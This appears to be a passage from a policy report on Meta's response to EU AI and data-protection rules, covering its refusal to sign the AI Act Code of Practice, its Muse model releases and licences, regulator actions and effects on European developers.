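The Commission also said that if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market but another company builds the model into a product sold there, the second company counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. It is doubtful that Meta's clause is a clear enough exclusion, because it expressly lets foreign companies sell products containing the models to Europeans.

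### Meta refuses to sign the Code

The Code of Practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers that sign and follow the Code have a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

Joel Kaplan announced on 18 July 2025, a year and a day after Meta's statement on Llama, that Meta would not sign the Code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He complained that the Code introduced legal uncertainties, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back frontier models and the European companies that wanted to build on them.

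The second complaint has some merit. The Code's safety chapter, for example, generally expects developers of the most capable models to bring in independent evaluators, which is more specific than anything in the Act. The first complaint is less convincing, because refusing to sign leaves a company with less certainty. The Commission replied that developers outside the Code would have to show compliance by other means and might face closer scrutiny.

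Most of Meta's competitors signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral, which, like Meta, releases open-weight models. Google signed despite having voiced worries similar to Kaplan's. xAI signed only the safety chapter. These companies may have disliked the Code as much as Meta did, but they evidently thought they could accept it.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, just over two years after Meta's statement. It can now demand information, examine models, restrict or recall them, and impose fines.

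### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, 16 months after the statement, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One part would postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The proposal left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged, so Meta would get no extra time for Llama.

The part on the GDPR is closer to Meta's original complaint. It would state in law that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI if they pass the balancing test and give people an unconditional right to object. It would also add an exception for sensitive data that remains in a training set despite a developer's efforts to keep it out. That would give much of the Cologne court's result a firmer basis in legislation.

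Another change, which would let more developers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, was only a proposal when Freshfields wrote about it as if it already applied. In July 2026 McGinley and colleagues still described the Commission's plan to simplify the GDPR as a legislative proposal. Unless that plan becomes law, a developer that wants to train on public posts containing other people's sensitive data has to rely largely on the Cologne ruling, which courts in other member states need not follow.

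## What did Meta release in the EU afterwards?

Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from European developers, but from April 2025 it offered image features to European consumers in its own products. In 2026 it switched from Llama to a new model family called Muse, and European developers can use at least one of the Muse models freely.

The table lists the main releases, including the Meta AI assistant, although it handled only text when it first reached the EU. Meta (2026) gives the date for its image generator, Muse Image, in a filing under the AI Act. The dates for Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2 come from *Muse Spark 1.2*, a page by the software vendor Opper.

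| Date | Model or product | Weights | Licence | Developers in the EU | Consumers in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Sep 2024 | Llama 3.2 (11B and 90B) | Open | Llama 3.2 Community License | No | Only in products from firms outside the EU |
| 20 Mar 2025 | Meta AI assistant, text only at first | Closed | Terms of service | Not a developer product | Yes |
| 5 Apr 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open | Llama 4 Community License | No | Only in products from firms outside the EU |
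| Late Apr 2025 | Questions about images on Ray-Ban Meta glasses | Closed | Terms of service | Not a developer product | Yes |
| 8 Apr 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | Terms of service | Unclear | On the EU market, according to Meta |
| 7 Jul 2026 | Muse Image | Closed | Terms of service | Unclear | On the EU market, according to Meta |
| Jul 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed | Terms of service | No, API preview in the US only | Unclear |
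| 5 Aug 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed | Terms of service | Unclear | Unclear |
| 10 Aug 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Open | Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes, in any developer's product |
| 2 Sep 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed | Terms of service | Unclear | Unclear |
| 15 Oct 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open | Muse Model License | Probably, not confirmed | Probably, not confirmed |
| 7 Dec 2026 | Muse agent | Closed | Terms of service | Not a developer product | Yes, adults only |

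### Image features for consumers

Meta added a voice assistant to its Ray-Ban glasses in France, Ireland, Italy and Spain in November 2024. In America, wearers could also ask it about images from the camera, but Meta left that feature out in the EU. The Meta AI assistant followed on 20 March 2025 in WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. European users could chat with it by text but not ask about photos. Meta said at the time that it had not trained the underlying models on its EU users' data.

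On 23 April 2025, less than a month after releasing Llama 4, Meta announced that glasses wearers in the EU would get the image feature the following week. The announcement came four weeks before the DPC published its position on Meta's training plans. The feature would let wearers ask the glasses about things they saw, such as a menu, but companies based in the EU still had no licence to build the same feature with Llama 4.

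Meta takes less risk with its own products than with open weights. If a regulator objects to the assistant, Meta can filter the answers, replace the model or switch the feature off in one country. It also earns money from the glasses and from time spent in its apps. Meta could therefore reasonably treat its products and open weights differently, but European law evidently did not stop it from offering multimodal AI in the EU.

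### Muse Spark and its training data

Meta released Muse Spark, the first model of the new family, on 8 April 2026. It accepts text, images, audio and video. *Life After Llama* describes it as a turn away from Meta's open-weight strategy. Nobody outside Meta could download the model, so Meta didn't need a licence clause about Europeans.

The training summary that Meta published for Muse Spark under the AI Act is the best evidence of how its position in Europe had changed. *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives "4/8/26" as the date Meta placed the model on the EU market. This must mean 8 April, not 4 August, because an outside group evaluated the summary on 21 July. Europe therefore got the model on the day of its release, at least formally. Meta does not name the product through which it made the model available there.

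Meta lists more than 10 trillion tokens of training data for each of three categories: text, images and video, and audio. Its sources include public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its AI. Meta does not give the share that came from Europeans, though it says the data covers the EU's official languages. The 2024 dispute began over this kind of material, which Meta later declared in an EU document, in the name of its Irish subsidiary, for a model it was offering in the EU.

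The summary contains little else of use. Meta was supposed to list the most important websites that its crawlers visited, but it refers readers to its developer site instead. It answers "No" to whether it has signed the Code of Practice, then refers readers to the same site instead of explaining how it respects rights holders who opt out of data mining. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, gave the document a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness in *Muse Spark* (2026), partly because of these links. The summary, last updated in July, probably covers version 1.1 as well, since Meta collected data up to June 2026, two months after the model came out.

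If the Commission accepts a summary this thin, the duty to publish one costs a developer very little.

Muse Spark is a closed model, so developers reach it through an API, which lets their software send requests to Meta's servers. Meta opened its July preview of version 1.1 only to developers in the United States, and it is unclear whether it has since extended access to the EU.

### Muse Glimmer

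On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters that accepts text, images and video. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta distilled it from Muse, training it to imitate that larger model. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone in any region use, change and sell the software. NVIDIA's *Muse Glimmer* page lists its deployment geography as "Global".

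A Berlin start-up that had no rights to Llama 4 can therefore run Glimmer on its own servers, fine-tune it on customers' invoices and sell the result. It doesn't need expensive hardware. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the developer Willison (2026) described running an 18-gigabyte version on his own computer and thought a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory would be enough. He also called the licence better than the "janky" Llama ones.

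Glimmer very likely qualifies for the AI Act's open-source exemption. By the rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token, Meta would have had to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold, which is a lot for a model of this size.

Meta released Glimmer eight days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but did not lift the exclusion for the older models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page listed Glimmer in its menu and still contained the EU restrictions on Llama.

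### Muse Spark Open and its licence

The second open release, Muse Spark Open, was much larger. Published on 15 October 2026, it has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, which reduces the compute needed to run it. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2 of the closed model. Meta gave the model additional safety training because the company cannot monitor how others use the weights.

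Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the new Muse Model License only as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, gives more detail:

- products built on the model must display "Built with Muse";
- companies that earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate licence from Meta to deploy it;
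- users must accept a policy on forbidden uses;
- these terms also apply to the model's outputs and to models derived from it.

Neither Meta nor Lambert mentions an exclusion of EU users, but the acceptable use policy could still contain one, as it did for Llama. Mixpeek, a software vendor, notes that the download on Hugging Face is gated, which usually means that people must accept conditions before they get the files. Such a gate could also block Europeans.

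The list of companies that host the model is a better clue to whether EU developers have a licence. One of them is Nebius, which *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a Dutch firm. Under a clause like Llama's, a company based in the Netherlands would have no right to offer the model, so EU developers probably have a licence. But Nebius is also a large supplier of computing power to Meta and may have its own agreement, so this remains unknown.

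If they do, the revenue limit, equivalent to $240 million a year, will not affect most start-ups, but large European companies such as SAP or Siemens would have to negotiate with Meta.

Constantin argues that the AI Act's open-source exemption rewards Meta's choice to publish a weaker model and keep its best one closed. That argument holds for Glimmer but probably not for Muse Spark Open. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence sets user thresholds or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses, and Muse Spark Open's revenue limit is hard to distinguish from either. Meta therefore probably has to provide the full technical documentation for that model.

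Meta has not published how many tokens it trained the model on, so whether the model also counts as posing systemic risk can only be estimated. If Meta used exactly 30 trillion tokens, the minimum implied by its summary for Muse Spark, the rule of thumb gives 6 × 42 billion × 30 trillion, or about 0.76 × 10^25 operations, which is under the threshold of 10^25. At 40 trillion tokens the model would be over it. The true figure is probably above the threshold, because Meta gives only minimum figures for its data and the estimate leaves out the later training that teaches a model to reason and use tools. In that case Meta could not have qualified for the exemption under any licence.

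Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said at the launch that Meta would generally not open-source its most powerful models, for reasons of both safety and capability. This applies everywhere, so developers outside Europe can't download Meta's best models either.

### The Muse agent

Meta also has a consumer AI agent called simply Muse, which can carry out tasks such as reading a user's e-mail, organising a calendar and preparing purchases. iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026) reports that it launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 and then in Canada. It reached the UK in November and the EU on 7 December.

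The EU waited 90 days and the UK about 77, a gap of about two weeks. This is a marked change from July 2024, when Meta promised its multimodal model to the UK but refused it to the EU.

Meta does not appear to have given a reason for the wait, but privacy regulators were involved in both places. The ICO, Britain's data protection authority, wrote in its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that it had made Meta's duties clear before the launch and that Meta had agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting.

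Three days before the EU launch, the DPC published the *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026). Several companies, which the DPC did not name, had planned to train their models on private messages that their agents could read. The DPC told them that this plan would break the GDPR, and they dropped it. Such messages also contain text from people who never consented and may not know that an agent is reading it.

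Meta may well have been one of these companies. The DPC is its lead regulator, and according to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026), Meta promised at the EU launch not to train on interactions containing e-mails or Instagram direct messages. If Meta was one of them, the regulator objected and Meta changed its product within weeks, whereas the dispute over public posts had taken almost a year. But the timing is the only evidence that these talks delayed the launch.

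Meta kept its opt-out approach for the rest of the data. By default, it can train on a user's conversations with the agent. Users who opt out also withdraw their earlier conversations from future training.

### What other developers did

Several other developers offered open multimodal models in the EU while Meta was withholding its own, and none of their licences excluded the region. The Chinese company Alibaba released the smaller versions of Qwen2-VL under Apache 2.0 in August 2024. The French company Mistral released Pixtral 12B under the same licence in September, two weeks before Meta released Llama 3.2. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 under its own terms, which forbid certain uses. Mistral's larger model, Pixtral Large, was free only for research, and Alibaba required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request a licence for its largest Qwen2-VL model.

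The Chinese company Tencent also excluded the EU from its licence for HunyuanVideo, an open-weight model that generates video, which it released in December 2024. The licence does not apply in the UK or South Korea either.

No EU regulator is known to have acted against Alibaba, Mistral or Google for publishing these models. Regulators did bring cases over other issues. In January 2025, for example, Italy's privacy authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek over its chatbot's handling of Italian users' data, but DeepSeek's weights stayed online.

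Google is the most useful comparison because, like Meta, it has the DPC as its lead regulator and holds vast amounts of personal data. In September 2024 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google had properly assessed the privacy risks before training PaLM 2, an earlier closed model. Six months later, Google released Gemma 3 in the EU. An open dispute with the DPC about training data therefore did not lead every large company to withhold its weights.

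Mistral's choice is less informative because it could hardly have excluded the EU, its home market. Alibaba has less to lose in Europe than Meta because its consumer business there is much smaller.

The firms' training data also differed. Meta planned to use its own users' posts, which had already drawn formal complaints. A company that trains on images from the open web may use just as much personal data, but it is less likely to draw complaints because the people in those images rarely find out. Its legal position is not necessarily better. The comparison therefore shows that a developer could publish an open multimodal model in the EU without any visible penalty for at least a year or two, but not that Meta would have avoided one in 2024.

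Most of these differences don't apply to Meta's own later conduct. Meta distilled Glimmer from a family of models that it says were trained on Facebook and Instagram posts, and released Glimmer in the EU under the same lead regulator. By then, the DPC's statement and the Cologne ruling supported Meta's position.

### Effects on European developers

Evidence of harm to European developers is anecdotal, mainly public complaints like those of Fer and Molnar-Kalo. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies gave up a product, switched models or moved work abroad because of the clause. One could get some idea by comparing how often developers built on Llama 3.2's image models in the EU with how often they did in Norway or the UK, where the privacy rules are nearly the same and only the licence differs.

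The loss was probably small for most European developers, because they had good substitutes. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions that involve images, Meta reported 60.3% for the largest Llama 3.2 model, while Alibaba reported 64.5% for its largest Qwen2-VL model. Among the small models, Mistral reported 52.5% for Pixtral 12B and Meta reported 50.7% for the 11-billion-parameter Llama. The companies ran their own tests, so small differences mean little, but Llama had no clear lead.

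The same was true when Meta came back. On MMMU Pro, a harder version of the test, Hugging Face lists 74% for Muse Glimmer, 73% for Google's Gemma 4 and 75% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6, which are all about the same size. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that were better than the best Western ones before October 2026, though his ranking is not specifically about images.

Some developers probably ignored the clause. Lambert observes that almost nobody displays the attributions that licences like Llama's require, and that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt. A hobbyist can more easily risk breaching the clause than a company whose customers or investors check its software licences.

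Developers who had already built on Llama had the most to lose. Unlike an American competitor, a European company with a product based on Llama 3.1 could not add image features by moving to the next version. It had to bring in a second family of models, test it and maintain both. Researchers who wanted to reproduce or extend published work on Llama's image models had no substitute, because they needed those specific models.
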